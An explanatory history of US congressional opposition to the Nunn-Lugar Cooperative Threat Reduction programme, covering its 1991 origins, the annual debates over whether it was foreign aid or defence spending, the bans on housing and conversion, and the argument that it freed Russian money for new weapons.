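# Opposition in the US Congress to paying for the security of other countries' weapons

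## What did the United States pay for, and how did Congress first agree to it?

Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is a US Defense Department programme that pays to secure and eliminate weapons of mass destruction in other countries. Congress created it in the last weeks of 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and over the next dozen years most of the money went to projects in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. It is also called Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors. Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar was a Republican from Indiana.

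Congress renewed the funding year after year, but some members remained opposed. They called the programme foreign aid, argued that it left Russia free to spend its own money on new weapons, and tried to make payments depend on what the president could certify about Russian conduct. These complaints date from the autumn of 1991, before any money had been paid out, and hostility to foreign aid defeated the first version of the plan.

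### Soviet weapons in 1991

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president. The coup failed within days, but power shifted from Moscow to the Soviet republics. That November, senators put the Soviet arsenal at 27,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991). Most were in Russia and the rest in other republics, chiefly Ukraine, Kazakhstan and what is now Belarus. Lugar worried most about the tactical weapons (artillery shells, mines and short-range warheads) because there were so many kinds and they were spread across more republics than the long-range missiles. He and Nunn feared that a republic or a rogue unit might keep some, that thieves might sell others abroad, and that unpaid weapons scientists might sell what they knew.

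On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered the destruction of all American ground-based tactical nuclear weapons and invited Gorbachev to do something similar, according to *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011). Gorbachev responded by pledging to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, and to go 1,000 weapons below the ceilings of START I, the treaty on long-range nuclear forces that the two countries had signed that summer. Soviet officials then told senators that they had about 15,000 weapons to destroy and wanted American help. One of Gorbachev's aides said the Soviet military would need 40 years to dismantle the whole arsenal with its existing facilities.

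### What the money bought

The programme had four objectives, as the Congressional Research Service, in *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, listed them in 2003:

- destroy nuclear, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction;
- transport, store, disable and guard the weapons on their way to destruction;
- set up safeguards against the spread of weapons, components and the materials for making them;
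- keep weapons scientists from taking their expertise to other countries.

The United States paid to cut up missiles and silos, guard warheads and plutonium, and find civilian work for scientists. By January 2002 the Defense Department had notified Congress of projects worth about $3.5 billion. About 55 per cent of that was for destruction and dismantlement, and 30 per cent was for the security of weapons and nuclear materials, which the department called "chain of custody". Another 11 per cent was for "demilitarization", which covered the conversion of arms plants and jobs for scientists. The department had actually spent about $2.4 billion by then.

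Those totals differ because each project went through several stages. The State Department first negotiated an "umbrella agreement" with the recipient country, which settled customs rules and the legal protection of American staff. The administration gave Congress at least 15 days' notice before it committed money to a project, and the two governments signed a further agreement on the details. The Defense Department then hired American firms to supply equipment and do the work, and paid them as the work advanced. So most of the aid arrived as machinery and services, and spending a project's money could take years.

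Several departments shared the work. Defense set the general policy, paid most of the early bills and managed the contracts. From October 1998 it managed them through a new Defense Threat Reduction Agency. State oversaw science centres in Moscow and Kiev that employed former weapons researchers. Energy worked on material security (guarding and accounting for plutonium and enriched uranium) and ran its own programmes to bring commercial work to Russia's closed nuclear cities. Commerce helped the new states build export controls.

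The Congressional Research Service put the Defense Department's part of the cost at $400 million for fiscal 1992, between $300 million and $400 million a year through fiscal 1998, and between $403 million and about $475 million a year from fiscal 1999 to fiscal 2004. That adds up to roughly $5 billion over thirteen years, not counting what the Energy and State departments spent. The first $400 million was about 0.14 per cent of the $291 billion authorised by the defence bill for fiscal 1992.

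### A vote every year

Congress handles defence spending through two laws a year. The defense authorization act sets policy and spending limits, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. The House and the Senate each pass their own version of both bills. A conference committee of members from the two chambers settles the differences, both chambers vote on the agreed text, and the president signs it. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, and the next round begins a few months later.

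For a programme like CTR this meant that no victory lasted more than a year. An opponent could try to cut the sum or add a condition in committee, on the floor or in conference, in either of two bills, and could try again the following year after losing. The arrangement also helped supporters, because members of both parties want the defence bill to pass, and a small provision in a large bill usually passes with it. But opponents can threaten to vote down the whole bill unless its managers take the provision out, as Republican senators did in November 1991.

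In 1990 Congress and the White House agreed on separate spending limits for defence, foreign aid and most domestic programmes, and barred shifts between them until 1993 (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Calling help for the Soviet Union defence or foreign aid was therefore partly a matter of rhetoric, but it also determined which limit the money counted against.

### The billion-dollar plan

Les Aspin, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, made the first proposal in August 1991, soon after the coup. He wanted to take $1 billion from the defence bill and spend it on food and medicine for the Soviet Union that winter. He argued that the danger had changed from a deliberate Soviet attack to chaos in a country with 30,000 nuclear weapons. He answered the objection that the budget agreement forbade the shift by saying, "It is defense by different means," the Los Angeles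 Times reported in *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, said the plan would break the agreement. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, called it a "raid" on the defence budget and said any such help should come out of foreign aid.

By the beginning of November Nunn had joined Aspin, and the plan had grown. It would let the president use up to $1 billion of Pentagon money to deliver food and medicine, convert Soviet arms plants to civilian production, retrain officers and weapons scientists, and help dismantle weapons. Nunn and Aspin had worked this out in secret with Cheney, national security adviser Brent Scowcroft and budget director Richard Darman. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Democrats Warn They May Drop Soviet Aid Package* (1991), they then presented it, to general surprise, to the conference committee on the defence bill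 just as the members were finishing.

The timing was bad because the country was in recession, Democrats were attacking Bush for travelling abroad while he blocked extended benefits for the unemployed, and Harris Wofford, a Democrat, had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania in an upset by stressing needs at home. Republicans made a similar charge against the Democrats. Dole's press secretary accused them of offering a "golden parachute for Communist airmen" while they scolded the president for neglecting jobless Americans. Some Democrats objected too. Christopher Dodd of Connecticut said that defence firms had laid off thousands of people in his state alone and that he could hardly explain to them why a billion dollars should go to the Soviet Union.

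The argument that the money belonged at home was weak on budgetary grounds. Under the budget agreement, the billion dollars could not go to unemployment benefits in fiscal 1992. On 10 September the Senate had refused, by 69 votes to 28, to move $3 billion from the Pentagon to domestic programmes, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. If the Soviets did not get the money, the Pentagon would keep it. But few constituents followed the budget categories, and Nunn said colleagues in both parties had told him that they agreed with him but their voters wanted help for Americans first.

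Dole and other Republican senators told Cheney that they would not vote for the defence bill with the provision in it. The Democratic leaders in the House realised that, without Republicans, they would have to find nearly all the votes for a $291 billion defence bill among their own members, many of whom disliked the Soviet aid plan. On 7 November they said publicly that they would drop the plan unless Bush asked for it. Bush did not ask. His administration repeated that it had "no objection" to having the authority, and on 13 November Nunn took the provision out, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* (1991).

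Accounts differ slightly on the cause of the failure. The newspaper gave equal weight to opposition in both parties and indifference in the White House. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Assistance to the Former Soviet Union 1991-2001*, blamed the administration's lack of support. It suggested that Bush may have been so slow because he had been heavily criticized during the Pennsylvania campaign for attending to foreign affairs. The two explanations are hard to separate. Bush's own advisers had helped write the package, so dislike of its contents cannot fully explain his silence. An open request from him would have made it somewhat safer for Republicans to support the package, but the same mood that frightened Congress made such a request politically risky for him.

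### The narrower amendment

Nunn had expected to try again in 1992, but he did so within two weeks. He entered into the record a new Harvard study of the dangers to nuclear control in a disintegrating Soviet Union. On 21 November he and Lugar hosted a breakfast for 16 senators, and by the following Monday about two dozen had signed on to a new text.

The revised proposal covered only weapons. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican and an original co-sponsor, explained that he could support it because it no longer included retraining for soldiers and arms workers or humanitarian aid. It covered destroying weapons, transporting and storing them before destruction, and safeguards against their spread. The ceiling fell to $500 million. The president had to certify that the recipient was committed to six conditions, from paying a substantial share itself to respecting human rights. Jesse Helms of North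 Carolina, a fierce critic of foreign aid, had contributed one of them, on verification. Nobody could commit any money until the White House budget director had counted it as defence spending, a rule that resolved Cheney's objection from August.

They also moved the proposal to a different bill, so that its opponents could no longer hold up the defence bill over it. The new text was an amendment to an uncontroversial bill that let the United States give surplus tanks and guns to NATO allies under a treaty on conventional forces.

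| Version | Ceiling | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspin-Nunn provision, early November 1991 | $1 billion | Food and medicine, conversion of arms plants, retraining, dismantlement | Nunn withdrew it on 13 November |
| Senate amendments, 25 November 1991 | $500 million for weapons; $200 million for an airlift | Weapons destruction and security; emergency transport of food and medicine | Senate voted 86–8 and 87–7 |
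| Final law, 12 December 1991 | $400 million for weapons; $100 million for an airlift | The same | Bush signed it |

On the same day, David Boren, the Oklahoma Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, and William Cohen, a Maine Republican, offered the humanitarian aid separately, as an emergency airlift. It won one more vote than the weapons money. The two amendments together came to $700 million, so the Senate approved well over half of what had been politically impossible twelve days earlier, under new labels and without the conversion work. Boren told his colleagues that intelligence agencies were giving serious warnings of instability, and Soviet visitors had been pleading for help in person. Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, had met a group of Soviet nuclear scientists and came away convinced. But the facts had not changed much in twelve days, and the larger change was that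 Dole and other Republicans had now put their names to the text.

### The debate of 25 November

Many speakers denied that the money was foreign aid. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, told his constituents through the record that he had voted against foreign aid for years and would probably do so again, but that he did not consider this money foreign aid. Dole asked those who voted for the money not to attack Bush later for spending it.

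Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, was the only senator who pressed the sponsors hard in the exchange over the amendment. He said that he shared their aim but doubted that the amendment would achieve it. He argued that "money is fungible", so if the United States paid for a task that Moscow had already promised to carry out, Moscow could spend the savings on something else. Intelligence reports showed that the Soviets were still modernising their long-range nuclear forces, and American taxpayers might therefore end up subsidising weapons that threatened them.

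Paul Sarbanes, a Maryland Democrat, had offered an answer before Wallop spoke. He said the recipient had to make a substantial investment of its own, so American money would not replace Soviet money. Wallop asked who would define "substantial," and Lugar said the president would. Nunn defined it by how far a republic cut weapons production, although the condition concerned what it spent on destroying weapons. He expected a large cutback by the spring because the republics were depriving the military of funds.

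Neither sponsor denied that money is fungible, and Nunn agreed that the food aid already on its way was fungible too. Lugar conceded that the Soviets might well eventually destroy the weapons at their own expense, but he replied that the United States had an interest in getting it done sooner and that the president could pay American contractors for the work. This argument has merit. If the danger is that somebody steals a warhead next year, a Soviet promise to dismantle it later is worth little, even if American help saves Moscow some money. But the argument does not show that the savings would be harmless, and Wallop said he still held the opposing view.

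Wallop also challenged the remaining conditions. A presidential report of February 1991 had found the Soviets in violation of the treaty limiting missile defences and the convention banning biological weapons, and he asked how a president could certify that they complied with arms control agreements. Nunn replied that the recipient had to be "committed to" complying, and that the president would judge whether it was. Wallop thought such phrases were deliberately loose, and that presidents of either party would take advantage of this whenever a violation became inconvenient. He did win one change. The draft could be read as permitting, or even paying for, the replacement of destroyed weapons, so Nunn rewrote the line on the spot to require recipients to forgo replacement outright.

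Joseph Biden of Delaware objected from the opposite side, saying he would have set no conditions at all. He argued that if a man were pointing a gun at your head and did not know how to unload it, you would not refuse to show him how because he had broken a promise to get rid of the dynamite in his garage. The comparison fits weapons that the Soviets wanted to destroy and could not, but it fits less well in Wallop's case, in which the Soviets spend the money they save on new weapons.

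The Senate adopted the amendment by 86 votes to 8. The eight senators against, all Republicans, were Hank Brown, Larry Craig, Don Nickles, Larry Pressler, John Seymour, Bob Smith, Steve Symms and Wallop. Dole, Dodd and Wofford voted in favour. Helms, whose name was on the amendment, was absent.

The White House's position is less clear. The Los Angeles Times, in *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid*, reported that the White House supported the new version. On the floor that afternoon, Nunn claimed only that the White House did not oppose it, and Dole, who led the president's party in the Senate, said he was not certain of the White House's position. These floor statements, from the Congressional Record, are better evidence than the newspaper report because Nunn had good reason to claim White House support if he had it.

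### Four hundred million dollars on paper

The amendment authorised the president to spend money but did not provide any, a problem Byrd saw at once. Congress was about to go home for the year, and only two appropriations bills were still open, an emergency supplemental and the foreign aid bill, which would probably wait until February. At Byrd's suggestion, the Senate urged the negotiators on the supplemental to include the funds. They did, but they cut the total from $700 million to $500 million, of which $400 million was for weapons, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress Approves Soviet Aid Package*. Bush signed both the authorising law and the supplemental on 12 December 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved later that month.

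Even then Congress had added nothing to the defence budget. The law allowed the president to transfer up to $400 million from the Pentagon's existing fiscal 1992 operation and maintenance funds or working capital accounts, as long as the forces did not need the money to stay ready. This had helped to win votes, because sponsors could say that the plan would take no money from domestic programmes. But any money for Russian warheads had to come out of other Pentagon activities. The transfers were also at the discretion of an administration that, as the Congressional Research Service observed, had played little part in developing or passing the programme.

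The administration used the authority slowly. By October 1992, after fiscal 1992 had ended, Congress was considering a House provision to extend for another year the authority to spend what remained of the first $400 million (U.S. House of Representatives, *Conference Report on the FY93 National Defense Authorization Act*, 1992). Reluctance was probably only part of the reason for the delay. The recipients were new states, and Washington needed an umbrella agreement with each. It signed Russia's only in June 1992. Many in Congress had imagined American officials flying in to lock up the weapons and take them apart, and had not anticipated that four departments at home and four governments abroad would each have a say in the details.

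In the autumn of 1992, before the first sum had run out, Congress passed a fuller law, the Former Soviet Union Demilitarization Act, and put another $400 million for the work into the regular defence appropriations act for fiscal 1993. The programme was now part of the annual defence legislation, so its opponents could vote on it every year.

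## Was it foreign aid or defence spending?

Foreign aid was never popular in Congress, and the House had historically supported it less than the Senate, so what members called the programme could win or lose it votes. Lugar recalled in an interview with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that some people had started from the position "not a dime for the Russians". In remarks that the Federation of American Scientists (1999) reproduced, he said his colleagues in 1991 were wary of any programme that even seemed to benefit Russia.

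The sharpest exchange over the label came in the House on 15 May 1996 (Congressional Record, 1996). Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican who chaired the Rules Committee, called it the "Nunn-Lugar Foreign Aid Program" and said the defence budget was the last place for it. Martin Hoke, an Ohio Republican, said members could "cloak it in all kinds of language" but it was still foreign aid to Russia. Lee Hamilton of Indiana, the senior Democrat on the International Relations Committee, replied that it was neither foreign aid nor a gift but an investment in American security. William Perry, the defence secretary, liked to call it "defense by other means".

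### Testing the two labels

The opponents were right that CTR was foreign aid in the ordinary sense of the term. The Congressional Research Service describes foreign aid as grants or concessional assistance, and CTR gave foreign governments equipment and services without asking for repayment. Hamilton could deny that this was a gift, but only in the sense that the United States got something in return.

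But people who defend ordinary foreign aid make the same argument. In March 1993 Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee on foreign aid spending, called for a $1 billion aid programme. He argued that the next year's defence budget would be $100 billion larger if the Soviet Union were still a military threat. If a security purpose were enough to make spending "defence", Leahy's programme would have counted as defence. Perry's phrase doesn't distinguish defence from aid either, since Aspin had used almost the same words about food and medicine in 1991.

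The supporters' better argument was that the money directly served American security. The 1993 law that restated the programme's powers, now in the U.S. Code's *Cooperative Threat Reduction with States of Former Soviet Union* (2010), allowed a project only if the president determined that it would "directly contribute" to American national security. Cutting up a missile built to hit the United States passes that test easily. A flat for a retired missile officer passes it less easily, and most of the fighting over whether to call the programme aid or defence was about projects of that kind. The programme was also cheap by military standards. The Defense Department put the cost of running America's long-range nuclear forces at about $8 billion a year, and the administration's CTR request for fiscal 1997 was $327.9 million, about 4 per cent of that.

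Opponents also exaggerated what Russia had received. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, told the House that more than $1.5 billion had gone to the Russian government. Hoke, another opponent, put the total at $1.2 billion and said only $500 million had been spent. Both spoke as if all the money were for Russia, although Solomon said in the same debate that 40 per cent would go to countries like Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

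Solomon's complaint about American troops was harder to dismiss. He said it was outrageous to help Russia house its officers while American service members needed better housing. The 1996 bill raised spending on that housing by 4.5 per cent. In 1991, budget rules had prevented Congress from moving the Pentagon's billion dollars to the unemployed, but they had never prevented it from moving money within the defence budget. By putting CTR in that budget, its supporters had made it compete directly with barracks for money. Solomon's own amendment, however, would have withheld the money for Russia and Belarus until the president certified ten points about Russian conduct, without transferring any of it to housing.

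### American contractors

Ronald Dellums of California, the senior Democrat on the House National Security Committee, answered Cox differently, saying that the money went to American firms. Joseph Kennedy of Massachusetts said that American companies received the "vast majority" of it.

Neither man gave a percentage, and the Congressional Research Service reported only that most of the funds were to pay American contractors. The law set no quota. Under the 1993 act the programmes were to draw on American technology and expertise "to the extent feasible", especially from private firms. "Most" is about as exact as the evidence allows. Some of the money went elsewhere. By May 2003 the programme had spent about $64 million, or 2 per cent of its total, on the centres that gave grants to former weapons scientists, and it also paid other American agencies for their work.

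Dellums was wrong to say the firms were dismantling warheads, because Russian officials insisted on doing that themselves. The American contracts covered missiles, silos, bombers and submarines, and the equipment for moving and storing warheads.

A high contractor share does counter Cox's description of cash flowing to Moscow, and it also made misuse harder. In 2001 Lugar pointed to the American firms managing projects on site and the audits of American funds, and argued that the checks were as strict as those under an arms control treaty (Carnegie Endowment, 2001).

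The share of the money paid to American contractors does not show who benefited. Suppose the Pentagon pays an American company $10 million to blow up silos in Russia. The company earns its fee and the United States faces fewer missiles. Russia gets $10 million worth of demolition, but how much that is worth to Russia depends on whether it would otherwise have paid for the work itself, not on the contractor's nationality. Congress banned building flats for Russian officers, even though the same company could have built them and the contractor share would have been just as high.

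Two related programmes show that who received the money was a separate question from what it was for. The Energy Department had a programme to find commercial work for weapons scientists, and in 1999 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that Russian institutes had received only about a third of its money. In that programme a small Russian share was a fault, because the aim was to support Russians. In 2002 Congress authorised the president to cancel some of Russia's Soviet-era debt if Russia put an equal sum into securing and destroying weapons. Although at least 75 per cent of the money for each project had to be spent in Russia, under the same law the debt relief did not count as assistance for the purposes of any law limiting aid to a country.

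### What followed from using the defence budget

Funding through the defence bill protected Nunn-Lugar from the annual fight over foreign aid. When the Senate resumed work on the foreign aid bill on 15 July 1994, 17 amendments were waiting, according to the Congressional Record (1994). One, from Jesse Helms, would have cut off funds for Russia while it was violating the convention on biological weapons. Another, from Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, would have let the president spend Russian aid money on Nunn-Lugar. In 1995 the new Republican majority cut aid to the former Soviet states, targeting Russia in particular.

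This protection had a drawback, because members of Congress could ask every year whether the money would be better spent on American defence. Officials in the first Bush administration had thought it would be. Floyd Spence, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House committee, told colleagues in 1996 that anyone in the mood to cut the defence bill now had a chance.

The choice of budget probably also influenced which projects were funded. Some analysts thought that the Defense Department had more say than the other departments because the money was in its accounts, and that it preferred destroying weapons to the programme's other tasks. The spending totals fit this explanation, but there are other possible reasons for them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan said they could not afford to eliminate the weapons on their territory, and Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let Americans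 into many of the sites where they wanted to improve security.

In fiscal 1996 Congress began to split the work among departmental budgets. It put $33 million into the State Department's budget and $70 million into the Energy Department's for projects that had started under CTR, and the science centres have stayed in State's budget ever since. By fiscal 2000 Congress was moving a large sum from ordinary economic aid for the region to non-proliferation work. Similar projects now counted as defence or foreign aid depending on which department ran them.

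### The projects that looked most like aid

Cox blamed President Clinton for stretching the programme to cover housing and the conversion of arms plants. Clinton's officials had argued for some of these uses, but Congress wrote them into law. The 1992 act added conversion and military contacts, a year before Clinton's own changes. The 1993 act added environmental clean-up and housing, with restrictions on both. It allowed housing only for personnel discharged because long-range nuclear weapons were being dismantled, and only where dismantlement required it and no other funds were available.

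| Use | Spent by May 2003 | First banned |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping exercises | No separate figure | Fiscal 1996 |
| Officers' housing | No separate figure | Fiscal 1996 |
| Environmental clean-up | $24 million, all in Belarus | Fiscal 1996 or 1997 |
| Job retraining | No separate figure | Fiscal 1997 |
| Defence conversion | $203 million | Fiscal 1997 |
| Military visits and contacts | $36 million | Not banned |

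The sums come from Defense Department accounts that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. The conversion figure combines direct conversion projects, the Defense Enterprise Fund (for joint ventures with American companies) and a smaller industrial partnership programme. The three figures in the table make up about 9 per cent of the $2.86 billion that CTR had spent by then. The true share may be higher, because the accounts have no line for housing. It was probably higher still in 1996, before several more years of spending on missiles and silos.

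Perry argued that housing was necessary because several of the new states had laws against demobilising a military unit unless its retiring officers had civilian homes. These countries were desperately short of housing, so without new flats they could not disband the missile units or finish eliminating the weapons. A sceptic could reply that a parliament can change its own law. Still, the bargain was not unusual, as Germany had paid for housing in Russia under the agreement for Soviet troops to leave East Germany.

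His reason for clean-up was similar. Ukraine and Belarus said that the Soviet military had badly damaged the land when it built missile bases there, and they wanted help with the damage as well as the missiles. Clean-up took about a third of the programme's spending in Belarus. Housing and clean-up were in effect part of what the US paid to get these countries to give up nuclear weapons. This was a strong argument in 1993, when the weapons were still there, but it was much weaker by May 1996, when Kazakhstan had none left and Perry expected Ukraine and Belarus to be free of them within the year.

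Conversion was the most expensive of these uses and the hardest to defend. Critics thought it would subsidise the Russian arms industry, and some wanted the money for defence plants at home. In 1995 the General Accounting Office found that most of the projects were converting plants that were already idle, so they removed little working capacity. The administration replied that an idle plant might reopen, either to rearm Russia or to sell advanced weapons abroad, and that the projects were meant to attract American investors. This is plausible but hard to check, since nobody can observe which factories would have reopened. The critics were wrong to treat conversion as mainly a Russian subsidy, since Russia received $36 million of the $127 million spent on direct conversion projects and Ukraine received $55 million.

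The Congressional Research Service does not record the administration separately defending job retraining or peacekeeping exercises. Retraining had been in the billion-dollar plan of 1991 but not in the narrower version that passed.

### The visit to Fort Riley

Todd Tiahrt, a Kansas Republican, told the House that American taxpayers had bought the fuel for two Il-76 transport planes to bring about 150 Russian soldiers to Fort Riley, near his district. The soldiers looked at the latest American hardware, rode in charter buses to Topeka to see an exhibition of the tsars' treasures, and flew home. Tiahrt asked the Pentagon where the money had come from and learned that some of it was Nunn-Lugar money. He said this was not what Congress had intended.

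Tiahrt was probably wrong about the law, because Congress had listed military contacts among the programme's purposes in both 1992 and 1993. The Defense Department wanted these contacts so that American officers could train their counterparts to protect weapons and weapons expertise. The tsars' treasures had no obvious connection to that aim. Dellums called it "a joke" to weigh a few visiting Russians against the removal of 3,800 warheads from deployment. He was right about the scale, since such contacts accounted for little more than 1 per cent of the programme's spending. But Tiahrt had complained about the purpose of the trip, which Dellums did not defend.

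Tiahrt did not say whether the soldiers had come for a peacekeeping exercise or an ordinary military visit. The fiscal 1996 ban stopped CTR from paying for more peacekeeping exercises, but the programme could still pay for ordinary visits.

### From yearly bans to a permanent one

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, and the next defence authorization act, for fiscal 1996, barred CTR from paying for peacekeeping exercises or housing. It also gave no new money to the Defense Enterprise Fund. The act for fiscal 1997 added job retraining and conversion to the ban. The Congressional Research Service dates the ban on clean-up to fiscal 1997 in its year-by-year account but to fiscal 1996 in another passage. Spence called clean-up, job retraining and conversion "noncore" and said that such activities had been at the heart of the controversy.

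Some opponents objected to conversion projects themselves, not just to paying for them with defence money. Benjamin Gilman, the New York Republican who chaired the International Relations Committee, proposed to forbid conversion projects with foreign aid money as well, and Spence supported him. If the use of defence money had been the only objection, Congress could have moved the work to the aid budget. Projects under the Defense Enterprise Fund and the industrial partnership programme continued despite the ban, as did those that used private money.

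Congress kept the bans for fiscal 1998. The act for fiscal 2000 made them permanent and also barred the programme from eliminating conventional weapons. All five bans were still in force in March 2026, under the U.S. Code section titled *Prohibition on use of funds for specified purposes*.

The bans changed the argument about housing. When Cox brought up officers' homes in May 1996, Dellums told him to read page 362 of the bill, which prohibited funding them. This was a little unfair, since Cox had acknowledged that the bill tried to deal with the problem. Solomon raised an objection that the ban did not resolve. He argued that even if no American money went into Russian officers' flats, American money for dismantling missiles left Russia with more of its own money to spend on housing.

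## Did the money free Russian funds for new weapons?

Solomon's complaint about officers' flats applied a point Malcolm Wallop had made to the Senate in 1991, that aid is fungible and so can free Russian money for other uses. By May 1996 this was a central argument against CTR in the House, and opponents could list what Russia was buying.

### The argument in 1996

Duncan Hunter, a California Republican who chaired the procurement subcommittee, began by saying that under START I each country had agreed to cut its nuclear weapons from about 12,000 to about 6,000 at its own expense. In the debate, reprinted in the Congressional Record, he said the United States had never agreed to pay for Russia's cuts. It had offered help in 1991 because Russian democracy looked fragile, and he said many members who now had doubts had supported the offer. Hoke added that the treaty did not specify who would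 pay. He thought the assumption was that each side would pay for its own cuts, and said Americans were now paying for both.

Solomon said Russia had found $5 billion for the war in Chechnya, a region trying to break away, and $2 billion for advanced submarines. He said it was also building a nuclear command bunker "the size of Washington, DC" at Yamantau Mountain. He asked why a country with that much money could not find the $200 million that CTR had been allotting to it. He gave no source for these sums beyond the newspapers.

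Hunter's list was longer and included an improved version of the SS-25 missile. He compared the two countries to neighbours who agree to disarm. In his view, helping a neighbour who needs a little extra money to disarm is a good deal, but not if the neighbour spends the savings on new weapons.

Gilman was more careful, saying only that Russia "may be better able to defray" the cost of the war in Chechnya because of the aid, and that this effect was inadvertent. His claim is the easiest to defend because it does not depend on anyone in Moscow having misused American money.

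Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican, told the House that he had not wanted to vote for Solomon's amendment because he thought anything that reduced the nuclear threat deserved support. He changed his mind when he learned that Russia had just tested a missile to replace the SS-18s that CTR was helping to destroy. In his view, the United States was paying to clear away "the garbage" while Russia paid for the replacements.

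Solomon's best evidence was a General Accounting Office (GAO) report, *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994), which he read from to the House. It concluded that Russia could meet its START I obligations without American aid.

Critics outside Congress made the same case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued in a 1996 paper that CTR had eased the Russian military's budget troubles and so freed resources for Chechnya and for modernisation. It wanted Congress to end the funding. But Cato also complained that the programme had done very little so far, and a programme that had delivered little cannot have saved Russia much.

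Analysts at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, were less hostile. Spring (1995), in *The Defense Budget for Defense*, wanted to spend that year's $365 million on the B-2 bomber, but he accepted that there was a strong case for funding a well-run dismantlement programme from the foreign aid budget. Moving the programme there would not have solved the problem of freed money, because Russia saves the same amount whichever American account pays. Spring feared a more direct subsidy, in which grants to weapons scientists helped to pay people who still designed weapons part of the time. The Heritage Foundation's *The Purposes of Russian Aid* also favoured continuing the programme, although it cited reports that American money had gone into Russian nuclear modernisation.

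The argument continued well after 1996. During his confirmation as defence secretary in January 2001, Donald Rumsfeld said Russia should not ask for more dismantlement money while it was still building new weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### How much money could the aid free?

The answer depends on something nobody can observe, which is what Russia would have spent on the task if the aid had never come. Call that amount D0, and call what Russia spends on the task with the aid D1. The freed sum, or displacement, is the difference:

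displacement = D0 − D1

The formula does not include the amount of aid. Even a large grant frees no Russian money if Russia would have spent nothing on the task without it.

Suppose the United States pays for $300 million of dismantlement in a year, roughly the sum Hunter complained about, and suppose for now that the work costs the same whoever does it. The table compares the result with Russia's defence budget around 2000, which was about $7.5 billion.

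| What Russia does | D0 | D1 | Freed sum | Extra work | Freed sum as share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps up all its own spending | $300m | $300m | $0 | $300m | 0% |
| Cuts its own spending by half | $300m | $150m | $150m | $150m | 2% |
| Stops its own spending | $300m | $0 | $300m | $0 | 4% |
| Would never have spent anything | $0 | $0 | $0 | $300m | 0% |

In every row the freed sum and the extra work add up to $300 million, so each dollar that frees Russian money buys no additional dismantlement. In the third row, the aid has the same effect as giving Moscow cash. In the fourth, which is what the programme's supporters believed, Russia has no extra money to spend elsewhere and the United States gets $300 million worth of destroyed weapons.

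The shares in the last column are more likely too high than too low for 1996, because budgets were worth more in dollars before the rouble lost much of its value in 1998. The $300 million is also too high for Russia alone, because it includes the other recipients' share. Solomon's figure for Russia is $200 million. If all of that replaced money Russia would have spent anyway, it would free less than 3 per cent of a $7.5 billion budget.

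But even a small share of a budget can pay for something dangerous. If Russia had saved the whole $300 million, the money would have covered 15 per cent of the cost of Solomon's submarines, or 6 per cent of what he said the war in Chechnya had cost. Spending it all on either would be an extreme case, since governments usually spread savings over many things, including pensions and wages.

### Equipment instead of cash

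The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters often replied that Russia received help in kind for specific projects and never any cash to divert. This answers the charge of misuse, but it does much less to prevent Russia from spending the money it saved on new weapons. An auditor who visits a Russian missile base can confirm that the crew is using an American crane to lift missiles, but not whether the defence ministry would have bought a crane if the Pentagon had not sent one.

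Aid in kind can still free less money than it costs, though supporters rarely made this argument. American contractors and equipment are expensive, and Russia saves only what it would have spent on the work itself. If Russian army engineers could have destroyed a group of silos for $4 million, a $10 million American contract for the same job saves Russia at most $4 million. At that ratio, $300 million of aid could free no more than $120 million. This ratio is invented, and the true one must have varied a great deal from job to job. Officials planned to send Russia cranes, welding tools, bulldozers and plasma cutters, and admitted to GAO that Russia already had similar items. The new equipment would have saved Russia little if its own was standing idle. For some procedures, however, Russian officials said that they lacked advanced technology, and aid for those could have saved Russia as much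 as it cost or more.

High American prices make the programme less of a subsidy to Russia, but they also mean that American taxpayers get less dismantlement for their money.

A better way to limit displacement is to make the recipient pay part of the cost, as the sponsors had promised in 1991. For fiscal 1998 Congress barred spending on Russian projects related to START II, the follow-on treaty, until the defence secretary certified that Russia had agreed to share their cost. In the formula, such a rule keeps D1 above zero. But it helps only if Russia's agreed share is more than it would have chosen to spend after receiving the aid. Even then, Russia may still save money. If it would have spent $300 million without aid and agrees to a share of $100 million, it saves $200 million.

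### Would Russia have destroyed the missiles anyway?

John Murtha, a Pennsylvania Democrat on the defence appropriations subcommittee, gave the simplest version of the supporters' answer. His subcommittee had funded the first aid in 1991. He told the House that the money was going to the purpose Congress had set. If the Russians had to use other money, he said, "they just would not demilitarize their nuclear weapons," which would mean that D0 was zero.

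Russia did not need American aid to dismantle its missiles and launchers, at least up to 1995. It had been dismantling missiles under arms control treaties for decades without American help. In 1994 Russian officials said they had already met all of START I's three-year limits and nearly half of its seven-year limits for delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers). GAO calculated from those figures that Russia could finish within five years. It judged that CTR officials had overstated Russia's need, and the officials then conceded that Russia could comply without the aid.

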